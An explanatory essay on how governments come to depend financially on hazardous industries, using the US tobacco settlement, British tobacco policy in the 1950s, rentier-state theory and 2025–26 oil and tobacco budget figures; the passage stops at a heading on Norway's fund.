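# Government fiscal and growth dependence on profitable hazardous industries

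## How a government comes to depend on a hazardous industry

Many governments get money from industries that do serious harm. They tax cigarettes, collect royalties on oil and, in some countries, own cigarette factories. This income gives them a reason to keep the industry going, which can conflict with their duty to limit the harm. Most of the evidence on this conflict concerns tobacco and oil. Artificial intelligence may create a newer form of it, in which governments rely on the industry for economic growth and share prices as well as tax.

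In 1996 Christine Gregoire, the attorney general of Washington State, sued the largest American cigarette makers, accusing them of targeting children and misleading the public about the safety of smoking. Two years later the makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with her and the attorneys general of 45 other states. The states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the agreement's purpose is to reduce smoking, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. But the agreement also gave the states a financial stake in cigarette sales, because the yearly payments vary with the number of cigarettes shipped nationwide. In January 1999 a North Dakota legislator asked the state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, whether there would be no money if virtually everyone in the country quit. She said that was right, according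 to the North Dakota Legislature's *1999 House Standing Committee Minutes*.

In March 2003 an Illinois judge awarded $10.1 billion to smokers who had sued Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, over its low-tar cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which would guarantee the smokers their money if the appeal failed. Philip Morris warned the states that it might then miss the $2.5 billion payment it owed them on 15 April. Christine Gregoire of Washington and 36 other attorneys general asked the judge to set a bond that would not interfere with the payments. They denied that they were protecting the company. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General said they filed their brief on behalf of the states and the citizens whose programmes the money supported. The judge cut the bond to $6.8 billion in April, the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris'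 Appeal Bond* reported. An appeals court made him restore the full sum, and in September the state's highest court lowered it again, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*.

### Hazard, restraint and dependence

A hazardous industry is a lawful business whose ordinary operation does serious harm or carries a serious risk of it. The cigarette industry is hazardous because its products kill people who use them as intended. An accident at a badly run bakery does not make baking hazardous in this sense. Restraint means any public measure that makes a hazardous industry smaller or slower than it would otherwise be, from a limit on advertising to a ban.

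Fiscal dependence is a government's reliance on one industry for money it would find hard to replace. It sets in when the money goes into regular spending. A government that saves even a large windfall, or spends it once on something that needs no upkeep, loses little when the windfall ends. The tobacco settlement did nothing to keep states from putting the money into regular spending. When a North Dakota legislator asked whether the state could spend its share on a dike in Grand Forks, Heitkamp said that it could spend the money on whatever it wanted, though she advised keeping it out of the general fund. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that every state under the agreement had the same freedom.

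States quickly came to rely on tobacco settlement money. In *Once Foes of Big Tobacco, States Have Been Hooked*, a Wall Street Journal article, Fairclough and O'Connell (2003) counted 21 of the 46 states using the money to help close budget shortfalls in fiscal year 2003, up from 16 the year before. Vermont was waiting for only $13 million from Philip Morris that April, but its attorney general had warned the governor and legislators that they might not receive money they had already spent.

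### Revenue, growth and share prices

An industry can matter to a government in three ways, and the most visible is revenue. The money may come from an excise (a tax on each unit of a good, such as a pack of cigarettes), a royalty on each barrel of oil, a settlement payment or the profits of a state-owned company. These sources give a government different incentives. If it doubles the excise on a pack and sales fall by a fifth, it collects 60% more, so a finance ministry can welcome a tax that reduces sales. A government that owns the company, however, usually profits by selling more. The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025) found that 17 countries, plus Taiwan, hold stakes in tobacco companies, which together make more than half of the world's cigarettes. In Lebanon, where the state tobacco monopoly's profits go to the treasury,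 the finance ministry praised the monopoly in 2019 for raising its revenue by 34%, according to *The Lebanese Regie state-owned tobacco monopoly*. Payments under the American tobacco settlement more closely resemble an excise, and *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* describes them as levies on each pack.

Growth dependence is reliance on one industry for a large part of economic growth, whether or not the industry pays much tax. A company that makes no taxable profit can still hire builders, buy equipment and keep suppliers busy, and voters tend to judge governments on jobs and incomes. Even a small industry can account for much of a country's growth if it expands quickly. If an industry makes up 2% of an economy and grows by 25% in a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth. If the whole economy grows by 2%, that is a quarter of the total. A policy that held the industry at its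 present size would remove that half point, even though tax receipts from the industry might not fall.

In the wealth channel, a government comes to depend on share prices. When shares rise, households that own them tend to spend more, public pension funds look healthier and the treasury collects more tax on gains. Fairclough and O'Connell write that the rising stock market of the 1990s increased American states' revenue from taxes on income and capital gains, and that governors and legislatures responded with popular programmes and tax cuts. When the economy later weakened, many states used money from the tobacco settlement instead of realigning their budgets. The earlier gains came from the market as a whole, so the episode illustrates the mechanism without establishing a stake in any one industry. It also suggests how one kind of dependence can lead to another. A government that depends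 on share prices can lose from a measure long before it takes effect, because investors can mark shares down on the day the government announces it.

### Dependence and lobbying

A dependent government has its own reason to protect the industry, even if no company asks it to. A finance minister who has never met a tobacco executive can still see in the budget how much revenue tobacco brings in. Companies also lobby to change governments' minds, and *Conflicts of interest and the role of governments in tobacco control* lists the tobacco industry's methods, which include campaign donations, jobs for former officials, charitable campaigns and funding for research that plays down the danger.

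In 1956, the British government discussed warning the public that smoking was linked to lung cancer. Brown (2008) reported on the Cabinet Secretary's notes of the discussion in *Smoking?*, an article for The Independent. Harold Macmillan, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), told his colleagues that tobacco brought in as much as three shillings and sixpence on the income tax would, and that he could not easily see how to replace it. He put life expectancy at 73 for a smoker and 74 for a non-smoker, and said the Treasury thought the revenue outweighed the difference. His argument concerned the government's own finances, but the industry also had continuing access to ministries, through the head of its advisory committee and a leading figure at Imperial Tobacco, the dominant British company. *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* (Berridge) describes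 this access and the £250,000 the industry gave for research into the disease.

Companies can also take advantage of a government's dependence on them without having had to persuade it to become dependent. In 2003, Philip Morris wrote to the attorneys general that their payments would stop if it had to post the full bond, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AGs Reviewing Impact Verdict Against Philip Morris*. The letter was lobbying, and it had force because the states' budgets relied on those payments.

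The distinction between a company's influence and a treasury's reliance on its money matters most for remedies. The Examination reports that Thailand excludes its state-owned tobacco company from the committee that sets tobacco policy, and that the country has raised cigarette taxes and required plain packs with graphic warnings. The company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022. Excluding a company from policymaking addresses its influence, but leaves the treasury as reliant as before on the company's payments. To reduce that reliance, the treasury needs replacement revenue from another source.

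An official's private interest in an industry is a separate problem from the government's dependence on it. *Conflicting interests, institutional fragmentation and opportunity structures*, a study of health taxes in Pakistan, describes a senator who owned a tobacco company and held important roles related to the industry. He would have had a motive to protect the industry even if the treasury had collected nothing from it.

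### Four questions about a stake

Judging how dependent a government is on a hazardous industry requires knowing what share of revenue or growth the industry provides, how easily the government could replace it, how soon the loss would come, and which level of government would bear it.

An industry's share of government revenue can mislead as a measure of dependence when taken alone. Suppose an industry supplies 8% of a government's revenue and a health measure halves the industry's sales. If the revenue falls in step with sales, the government loses 4% of its total revenue. To make up the loss, its other taxes, which supply the remaining 92%, would have to yield a little over 4% more. That would be unpleasant but feasible for a government with broad taxes and some room to raise them. It would be much harder for a government that has few other taxes or whose law forbids raising them.

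Macmillan's Britain had a broad income tax but would still have faced a large revenue gap without the tobacco duty. Tobacco supplied 16% of central government revenue in 1950, according to Berridge. In April 1956 an MP asked Macmillan which services cost about as much as the duty raised, and what would replace it if people stopped smoking. According to Hansard (1956), the official record of Parliament, Macmillan replied that the duty brought in an estimated £660 million, roughly the combined cost of the National Health Service, National Assistance (welfare payments to the poor) and subsidised milk and food. He dismissed the question of a replacement as hypothetical. Privately, he put the income tax rise needed to replace the duty at three shillings and sixpence in the pound, or 17.5 percentage points, which may explain why he avoided the question in public.

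The same loss can be manageable if it is spread over time. Over ten years, the 4% gap in the hypothetical case becomes 0.4% of the budget a year. American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, so the states had two decades to adjust. The missed payment of 2003 would have given them a few weeks, and most states must by law balance their budgets within one or two years.

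Restraining a hazardous industry also tends to cost a government money before it produces benefits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a cap on nicotine in cigarettes, and its *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* gives a primary estimate of $30.6 trillion in benefits over 40 years. Most of that figure is the value the agency places on longer and healthier lives, which is not revenue a government can spend. The agency did not quantify savings in medical costs, and it expects most of the benefit from young people who never start smoking to come after the 40 years. Excise revenue would begin to fall as soon as people bought fewer cigarettes.

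That proposal would reduce both federal and state tax revenue, though only the federal agency would decide on it. Such splits can either weaken or strengthen a government's financial interest in the industry. Because settlement payments follow national sales, Heitkamp could tell her legislators that if nobody in North Dakota smoked, the state would still receive its share. She could support tobacco control at home with almost no loss of settlement money, though the state might lose cigarette tax revenue. A national measure could reduce the payments, and so could a court order that threatened to bankrupt a manufacturer; one county judge in Illinois put a payment to 46 states in doubt.

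### From a stake to a decision

A large stake gives a government a motive, but it is harder to establish whether the motive changed what the government did. The American case of 2003 is unusually clear because the state attorneys general who filed a brief to lower Philip Morris's appeal bond named the payments their states expected from the company as their reason. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, published an explanation that attributed the brief solely to fiscal stress. Even so, the size of the stake did not predict who signed. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. It apparently did not sign, and neither did New York, going by California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Maine, which expected $20 million, did not sign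 either. The Bangor Daily News reported that its attorney general thought it was hard to know whether the company could afford both the bond and the payment.

The brief also may not have weakened any restraint on smoking. Oklahoma's attorney general told Fairclough and O'Connell that a bankrupt Philip Morris would sell just as many cigarettes. If he was right, the states protected their income at some risk to the plaintiffs' security, with little effect on how much people smoked. New York had just passed one of the country's toughest laws on smoking in public places, even though it was hoping to sell bonds backed by its future tobacco payments.

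The British record is harder to interpret because ministers had several reasons to delay. Berridge finds that they worried about revenue, unsettled science, the awkward subject of air pollution and the electoral danger of interfering with a habit that millions enjoyed. In January 1957 Peter Thorneycroft, Macmillan's successor as Chancellor, said in a speech that the Treasury did not want too many people to stop smoking. When an MP challenged the government over the remark that March, the health ministry's spokesman replied that the Medical Research Council was still reviewing the evidence (Hansard, 1957). Revenue and scientific doubt were both reasons to wait, so the delay alone does not show which counted for more. Berridge also reports a smaller but more telling episode, in which Macmillan wanted a ministerial statement on smoking held back until after the 1956 budget, timing that medical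 uncertainty does not explain.

Answering the question takes several kinds of evidence. Budgets and tax returns show the size of a government's stake. Contracts and court filings can show who loses money and when, and occasionally include a government's own reasons. Growth and market figures measure exposure, though officials may never have looked at them. Comparisons across many governments can show whether the dependent ones regulate less on average, but other causes are hard to rule out. For example, a tobacco-growing region may have both tobacco revenue and voters who like tobacco. Case histories are needed to establish the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time, but they cover one place at a time. Public statements show that officials know about a stake, or want an audience to think they value it. Projections of future revenue depend on their assumptions. A formal model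 can show the conditions under which a stake would be expected to weaken regulation, but not whether any actual government behaved that way.

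## When theory expects a revenue stake to weaken regulation

The idea that governments are lenient with industries they depend on is older than the tobacco settlement, and political scientists have applied it to business in general. Their theories help identify when a revenue stake should weaken regulation and when it should make little difference.

### Investment as a limit on policy

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in his book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and his article "The Market as Prison" (1982) that governments protect business because they need companies to invest and cannot order them to do so. Farrelly (2007), who discussed the article on his blog, explains that a government in a market system cannot compel people to put money into industry, hire more workers or lower their prices, so it has to induce them to. If a law makes investment less profitable,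 companies invest less and some people lose their jobs, without anyone having to plan this as a punishment. Voters may still blame the government, and officials who foresee that reaction may never propose the law.

Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and it does not depend on lobbying. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees a recent example in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a car factory.

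Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine the broader claim that all governments under capitalism must protect the owners of productive wealth. They concluded that the claim is false once a policy is in place, because a government with suitable taxes and transfers could divide consumption between wage earners and owners in almost any way and the owners would still invest.

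An example much cruder than their model shows how this is possible. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can reinvest it at 10%. The government takes half of whatever the owner withdraws but does not tax reinvested profit. An owner who withdraws the money now keeps $50, and one who reinvests it and withdraws it next year keeps $55. Reinvesting therefore earns 10%, the same return as without the tax.

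The result changes if the government announces the tax this year but does not start collecting it until next year. The owner can withdraw $100 untaxed this year, or wait and keep $55. Most owners would withdraw the money, and investment would fall until the tax began. Przeworski and Wallerstein found in their model that a policy that does not reduce investment once it is in force can still reduce it while people expect it. If a government needs two years to pass such a law and faces an election before then, it may abandon a policy that would have done no lasting damage.

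Their result concerns how a society divides income, and it applies only partly to hazardous industries. Regulation usually makes the industry less profitable, and a tax on withdrawals would not persuade a cigarette maker to build a factory it did not need. But investors can move their money elsewhere, and former smokers can spend theirs on other things. Lindblom's argument is therefore weak for a small industry whose workers and capital can easily move, but stronger for one that makes up a large part of a country's investment, because other businesses would struggle to replace that investment quickly.

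Governments also adopt many policies that employers dislike. Paster, writing about business and social policy, asks how, if business is so privileged, capitalist societies established social benefits and workers' participation rights, which raise labour costs and limit employers' freedom. Lindblom himself suggested that a government could compensate companies financially for strict regulation, for example by guaranteeing their profits. That could protect investment, but it would cost the treasury money. Governments may also accept some loss of investment when voters want a policy badly enough.

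### States that live on oil

Lindblom's theory starts from the government's need for private companies to keep the economy going, while rentier-state theory starts from the government's own income. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. According to *The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), Hossein Mahdavy published the earliest modern study of such states, largely about Iran, in 1970. Little more appeared until 1987, when Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book on the subject.

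Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defined a rentier state by four features. Rent, meaning income from owning a resource, dominates the economy. It comes from abroad, so it can support the country without a strong productive sector at home. Only a few people help to generate it, and the government receives most of it. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this description closely. Oil provided more than 90% of their budget revenue but employed no more than 2% or 3% of their workers.

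A government in this position puts much of its effort into distributing money. Kuwait bought land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with market value, and citizens across the oil states could generally expect a government job. Beblawi described the budget in these states as a spending programme with almost no taxes on the population to fund it, and argued that people who are taxed so little make far fewer demands for a say in politics.

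Beblawi was explaining politics in the Arab world, not the regulation of hazardous industries, but his account suggests two reasons why a rentier state might avoid restricting a hazardous industry that provides its income. The state would have trouble replacing the income because it has few other taxes to raise. Its citizens might also have little power to make it act on the harm the industry causes. A tobacco excise does not create a rentier state in this sense, because the money comes from the country's own smokers.

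Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) challenged the political side of the theory. Many studies had found less democracy in countries with more oil. Haber and Menaldo objected that these studies covered short periods and could have mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. For instance, weak institutions might have made a country both authoritarian and reliant on oil. To remove fixed differences between countries, they used data going back to 1800 and in effect compared each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to block democracy.

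Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s, and that oil wealth strongly inhibited moves to democracy from about 1980. Data from most of the earlier years provide little evidence of oil's effect, since no country produced as much as $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even where production was large, a handful of international companies kept most of the rent. In the 1970s governments nationalised the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them, and the money began to reach the state. After 1980, countries below the $100 threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it.

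Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 resource-reliant states and judged that 45 of them had benefited or been unaffected, because most became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that this shows nothing without a comparison group. Countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy over the same period.

Later work has favoured Andersen and Ross. Lall repeated the analysis with a better method of handling missing data and found the negative relationship only after the nationalisations. Andersen and Ross were more careful in the published abstract of *The big oil change*, writing only that Haber and Menaldo "might be correct" about the earlier period. The timing fits the idea that an industry's wealth affects a government's behaviour once the government receives it. But oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, so the dates alone cannot separate the effect of higher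 prices from that of government control. The dispute is also about democracy rather than regulation, and an undemocratic state can still regulate an industry strictly.

### A rule for when to restrain

A simple rule brings these arguments together. A government restrains an industry when the value it puts on the harm avoided is greater than the revenue it would lose, multiplied by the cost of replacing each dollar:

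V > c × R

V is the value the government puts on the harm avoided, R is the revenue lost and c is the cost of replacing each dollar of that revenue. This cost can exceed a dollar because other taxes discourage useful activity, take money to collect and anger voters. When c is 1.5, a government that would lose $100 million restrains the industry only if it values the harm avoided at more than $150 million. A rentier state with hardly any other taxes would have a much higher c, and could reject the same measure even if it took the harm just as seriously.

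Harold Macmillan's argument to the British Cabinet in 1956 had roughly this form, with a small V set against a large c × R.

Growth and share prices require two more terms:

V > c × R + g × G + w × W

G is the output the country would lose, and W is the fall in the value of shares. The weights g and w measure how much the government cares about a dollar of each, apart from the lost tax, which R already includes. Suppose the government in the example values the harm avoided at $180 million. If it considered only the $150 million cost of replacing revenue, it would restrain the industry. But if the measure also reduced output by $400 million, and the government gave each dollar of that a weight of 0.1, the total cost would rise by $40 million to $190 million, and the government would leave the industry alone. An industry that pays little tax can therefore still avoid restraint if restraining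 it would reduce output enough, which is why growth matters in the case of AI.

A government may give share prices a lot of weight when many voters or politicians own shares. Beblawi describes how the Kuwaiti government rescued the country's stock market after a setback in 1976 and 1977. When the Souk al-Manakh, an unofficial market, crashed in 1982, the government refused to repeat the full rescue but compensated "small" investors, including people with claims of up to $6.75 million. Key members of the government and parliament had speculated heavily in both episodes. The case shows how far a government may go to protect share prices, although Kuwait's government was covering investors' losses rather than deciding whether to restrain an industry.

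### Immediate losses and distant harms

The rule is harder to satisfy when the revenue would be lost immediately but the harm is distant or uncertain. Suppose restraint would cost a government $150 million today, including the cost of replacing the revenue, and would prevent $1 billion in harm. If the harm were certain and immediate, the government would act. If the harm were certain but 20 years away, and the government discounted the future at 5% a year, preventing it would be worth about $377 million today. If the harm were immediate but only 25% likely, preventing it would be worth $250 million. The government would still act in either case. If the harm were both 20 years away and only 25% likely, preventing it would be worth about $94 million, and the government would not act.

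The discount rate matters a great deal. At 10% a year, preventing a harm that is certain to cost $1 billion in 20 years is worth about $149 million today, just less than the cost of prevention. A minister who expects to leave office within four years may discount the future even more steeply, because the lost revenue will appear in the minister's own budget while somebody else will have to deal with the harm.

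A large enough harm can justify restraint even if it is unlikely, so uncertainty does not always favour the industry. In the example with both delay and doubt, a harm ten times as large would be worth about $942 million today, and the government would act. But uncertainty also gives a government a respectable reason to wait for better evidence while it keeps collecting the money. Waiting is sensible if the evidence will arrive soon and the government can still prevent the harm afterwards, but a government that depends on the revenue has a reason to underestimate the risk that the harm will become irreversible first.

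### Why a treasury may prefer a higher tax to a ban

How a restraint affects revenue depends on its form. A higher cigarette tax, for example, can reduce smoking and still raise revenue. If a pack costs $10, including $4 of tax, and smokers buy 100 packs, the government collects $400. Suppose the price elasticity of demand is -0.4, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 0.4%. If the government adds $1 to the tax and sellers pass all of it on, the price rises by 10% and sales fall by 4%, to 96 packs. The government now collects $5 per pack, or $480 in total. It gains $96 from the extra dollar on the remaining packs and loses $16 on the four that smokers no longer buy.

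Prohibition reduces revenue to zero, so a revenue stake can lead the same government to favour a higher tax and oppose a ban. It can also make a government reluctant to reduce smoking by means other than tax. If an advertising ban cut sales to 96 packs with no change in the tax, revenue would fall to $384. Fewer people would smoke in either case, but the government would collect $96 more with the higher tax.

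| Measure | Tax per pack | Packs sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $4 | 100 | $400 |
| $1 tax rise | $5 | 96 | $480 |
| Advertising ban with the same effect on sales | $4 | 96 | $384 |
| Prohibition | none | 0 | $0 |

The treasury would support higher taxes only up to a point. If each further dollar of tax reduced sales by another four packs, revenue would peak at $841, with a tax of $14.50 a pack and sales of 58 packs. Above that point, a higher tax would still reduce smoking but would raise less money. At $25 a pack, the government would collect $400 from only 16 packs, the same revenue as at the start. These figures are illustrative and should not guide an actual tax, because smokers might respond differently to such large increases and many would turn to smuggled cigarettes.

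Raising the tax also makes a later ban more expensive. With c at 1.5, a ban at the original tax would cost the government $600, or $6 per pack. After the $1 rise, it would cost $720, or $7.50 for each of the 96 packs still sold. A tax rise can thus reduce smoking while making the government more dependent on revenue from those who continue to smoke.

The cost of a ban would be somewhat lower, since smokers would spend their money on other things. If they spent the original $1,000 on other goods and a tenth of that went in tax, the government would recover $100 of the $400. But illegal cigarette sales would bring in no excise and would cost money to police.

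### Where the theory is weak

The rule treats a government as a single decision maker, although its ministries have different priorities. A health ministry deals with the patients, while a treasury has to fill the gap in the budget. Suppose the health ministry values the harm from each pack at $9 and the treasury at $3. If a ban costs $6 a pack, the health ministry would support it and the treasury would oppose it. Both might still support the $1 tax rise, which reduces smoking and raises revenue. Predicting the result of such a dispute requires knowing which ministry has the final say, as well as the size of the stake. A health ministry may also have its own stake if tobacco taxes pay for its programmes.

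Officials may also have personal reasons. Beblawi cites an account of the Gulf in which a prince who headed a ministry could draw on its budget or take a share of its spending on major projects.

Nobody can directly observe the value a government puts on harm. If a government rejects a ban, an analyst can always say that it must have valued the harm at less than the revenue, so the rule can explain any decision. The rule is more useful for predicting how governments will differ. If two governments face the same harm and have similar voters, the one that would find the revenue harder to replace should restrain the industry less. It should also be more willing to raise an excise than to reduce sales in ways that bring in no money.

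Dependence can even encourage a government to prepare to do without the industry. If a petrostate expects demand for its oil to collapse within 20 years, it will need other income whether or not it restrains production. Each new source it develops lowers the cost of replacing oil revenue, which makes restraint easier to afford. But the same expectation could instead lead the government to sell as much oil as possible while demand lasts.

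A state that finds new income does not necessarily come to depend on taxes. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that Middle Eastern states have been inventive in finding new sources of rent but are still far from having productive economies. Malik (2017) contends that research on the region has overstated the role of oil and should include income from foreign aid, workers' remittances and governments' manipulation of the economy. Beblawi reported that oil, remittances, aid, tourism and the Suez Canal together made up about 45% of Egypt's economy in the 1980s. A government that replaced its oil revenue with aid and canal fees would have less reason to protect the oil industry, but it could remain just as independent of its taxpayers.

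## Tobacco and oil revenue in government budgets

Budgets give an estimate of R, the revenue a government would lose by shutting down an industry. The largest estimates come from oil states. Saudi Arabia received 606.5 billion riyals from oil in 2025, or 55% of its total revenue of 1,111.8 billion, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report*. The other 45% would not have covered state employees' pay of 574.5 billion riyals. Oil and mineral royalties supplied 73% of Iraq's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to finance ministry data in Arab News' *Iraq's budget deficit surges 346% as oil revenues slump* (2026).

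Tobacco supplies much smaller shares of revenue, and they are harder to calculate. Indonesia collected 221.7 trillion rupiah from all excises in 2025 (Indonesian Ministry of Finance, *Publikasi APBNKITA Q4 2025*). By the end of July, tobacco had brought in 121.98 trillion (MUC, *Cigarette Excise Revenue Reaches IDR 121.9 Trillion, Grows by 9.6%*, 2025), or 96% of the 126.85 trillion in excise collected by then (VOI, *Acceptance Of Customs And Excise Reaches IDR 171.07 Trillion Until July 2025*, 2025). If tobacco kept that share all year, it yielded about 213 trillion, just under 8% of government revenue. Total revenue was about 2,752 trillion, based on the ministry's figures for customs, excise and non-tax revenue and the provisional tax total in MUC's *Tax Revenue Falls Short in 2025, Reaching Only 87.6% of the Target*.

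A state monopoly, China Tobacco, sells almost all the cigarettes in China. The industry's taxes and net profit together passed 1.65 trillion yuan ($243.5 billion) in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *China has world's largest smoking population*. NDTV, relaying a New York Times report, puts this at roughly 7% of government revenue and nearly equal to defence spending. The share is lower, about 5%, when measured against the 33.1 trillion yuan in taxes and fees that the tax authority collected that year, a broader measure of revenue reported by China Daily (2026).

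| Government | Period | What the figure counts | Share of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | January to September 2026 | Oil revenue and mineral royalties | 73% | Arab News |
| Saudi Arabia | 2025 | Oil revenue | 55% | Saudi Ministry of Finance |
| Indonesia | 2025 | Tobacco excise (estimate) | Just under 8% | Indonesian Ministry of Finance, MUC, VOI |
| China | 2025 | Tobacco taxes and all the industry's net profit | 5% to 7% | South China Morning Post, NDTV, China Daily |

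Oil's share of revenue can fall without a government becoming less dependent on oil. In Saudi Arabia, the share fell from 60% in 2024 to 55% in 2025 because oil revenue dropped by a fifth, while revenue from other sources grew by only 1%. The deficit more than doubled, to 276.6 billion riyals, and the government borrowed the whole amount. Iraq's figure is misleading in the same way. Its oil revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 50.8% lower than a year earlier. If its other revenue had stayed the same, oil's share would have fallen from about 85% to 73% while the government was running out of money.

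American state and local governments together get less than 1% of their general revenue from tobacco excises, not counting tobacco settlement payments. New Hampshire relies on its tobacco tax more than most states because it has no tax on wages or general sales. The Canadian province of Alberta depends much more on oil and gas. It drew about a quarter of its revenue from non-renewable resources in the mid-2020s. That income had fallen by about two-thirds in a single year in 2015–16. Alberta has no provincial sales tax and by law must hold a referendum before introducing one, so lost royalties would be harder to replace than their share of revenue suggests.

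### Excises, royalties, company taxes and dividends

How a government collects revenue can greatly affect how much that revenue fluctuates. When an excise is a fixed sum per pack, the revenue depends on how many packs people buy, whether or not the manufacturer makes a profit. Smokers pay most of the tax through higher prices, and the revenue changes slowly because smoking habits do. However, changes in payment deadlines can distort a single year's receipts. VOI reports that Indonesia's excise revenue grew in the first seven months of 2025, although tobacco production fell by 3.3%, because the government had cut manufacturers' payment period from three months to two.

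A royalty is a charge on extraction, usually a percentage of the value of each barrel. A company tax takes a share of what remains after costs, and a dividend goes to the state as the company's owner. If a barrel sells for $80 and costs $30 to produce, a 10% royalty takes $8 and leaves a profit of $42. A company tax of 50% takes $21, and a state that owns the whole company can take the remaining $21 as a dividend. If the price halves to $40, the royalty also halves, to $4, but the profit falls to $6, so the tax and the dividend bring in only $3 each. The state's income from the barrel drops from $50 to $10. Owning the company gives the government more money from each barrel, but exposes it to a larger loss when the price falls.

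A government that owns a company can also collect more money from it without raising a tax. China recently increased the share of profits that state-owned companies must hand over. Wang (2026) reported in *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* that these payments rose by nearly 79% in 2025, to 375.08 billion yuan. Analysts told the newspaper that the aim was to relieve pressure on the budget and pay for social welfare. Tobacco is in the category with the highest rate, 35% of after-tax profit.

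Even if China Tobacco had paid the entire 375 billion yuan, dividends would have made up less than a quarter of the Chinese tobacco industry's 1.65 trillion yuan. The rest would be tax and retained profit. Retained profit belongs to the state, but the finance ministry cannot spend it until the company hands it over, so the 5% to 7% in the table probably overstates what the budget receives. The Examination's *China Tobacco by the numbers* puts the payment to the central government in 2022 at $213 billion, compared with a defence budget of $214 billion. The monopoly also regulates the industry, and measuring how such ownership affects tobacco control requires statistical studies.

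### The break-even oil price

The fiscal break-even oil price is the price per barrel at which a government's budget would balance. To balance its 2025 budget, Saudi Arabia would have needed 883.1 billion riyals from oil, 46% more than it received. Oil averaged $67.74 a barrel that year, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) price assumptions reported in IANS's *IMF sees oil at $95.74 in 2026* (2026). If oil revenue rose in proportion to the price, the break-even price was roughly $99. Bloomberg Economics estimates the Saudi break-even at $97, Gulf Times (2026) reported.

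Published estimates of break-even oil prices vary widely. The IMF put Iraq's at around $84 in 2024, up from $54 in 2020, according to Arab News. July 2025 estimates carried by S&P Global were $99 for Iraq, $93 for Saudi Arabia and $42 for the United Arab Emirates. The IMF also revises its figures. In its autumn 2022 report, it projected a Saudi break-even of $73.30 for that year, then raised it to $85.80 the following spring, after exports had fallen short and the government had spent heavily late in the year. *The breakeven oil price is a poor guide*, published by AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, finds that the IMF's final estimate for Saudi Arabia was higher than its first for every year since 2018 except 2020.

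The 2026 war with Iran showed how misleading the measure can be. Middle East Forum's *Why 2026 Will Be a Tough Year for Middle Eastern Oil Producers* reported that, before the war began on 28 February, forecasters expected a glut of oil and a price of around $55 a barrel, at which nearly all the large Middle Eastern exporters would run deficits. In April, the IMF (2026) reported that the war had nearly halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply. By October, the IMF was assuming an average price of $95.74 for the year, 41% higher than in 2025.

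That is well above the IMF's break-even price for Iraq, yet Iraq's revenue covered only 59.3% of its spending from January to September. A break-even price assumes that the country can export its usual number of barrels, which Iraq could not do. Oman, which could send all its exports by other routes, raised production and was heading for a surplus, according to a forecast by the research firm BMI in Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026).

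Saudi Arabia was in between. It could pipe much of its oil to the Red Sea, and in July the IMF (2026) judged that higher prices had more than made up for the lost volume, but still projected a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for 2026. By September the Saudi finance ministry expected 4.9%, or 245 billion riyals, against a planned 165 billion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows* (2026). The government expected this large deficit even though the average oil price for the year was close to Bloomberg's break-even.

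Lost exports explain part of this. Abu Omar and Bercetche (2025) reported in *Saudi fiscal outlook hinges on oil price recovery, production growth, IMF says* that an IMF official had said the previous autumn that a million more barrels a day would improve the Saudi fiscal balance by 3.2% of GDP. A loss of the same size would presumably do comparable damage. Higher spending explains another part. Spending in 2026 was about 4% higher than the year before, at 1.44 trillion riyals, according to updated estimates in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027 as growth set to rebound* (2026). Governments tend to spend more when oil is expensive, which raises the oil price they later need to balance their budgets. By 24 November, when the cabinet approved the 2027 budget, Brent crude, the international benchmark, had slipped below $90.

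Even an accurate break-even price leaves out savings. A government with large reserves can withstand an oil price below its break-even for many years, while one without them may have to cut salaries within months. BMI expected Kuwait's deficit to reach at least 18.9% of GDP in the year to March 2027, the widest in the Gulf. But *Fiscal breakeven oil prices seen as key differentiator in GCC outlook* (Alagos, 2026) quotes an analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P who counts Kuwait among four Gulf states whose "large fiscal assets" let them absorb a sharp fall in revenue. Iraq, which is not one of the four, was probably in more trouble, even though its forecast deficit was much smaller, at 6.2% of GDP.

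The non-oil primary balance is a better measure of dependence than the break-even oil price. It is a government's non-oil revenue minus its spending, excluding interest payments, and it shows how large the gap would be without oil money. The IMF put the Saudi gap at 23.3% of the non-oil economy in 2025 and projected 22.2% for 2026. The large change in the oil price barely affected the gap because neither non-oil revenue nor spending depends directly on that price.

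### Norway's fund

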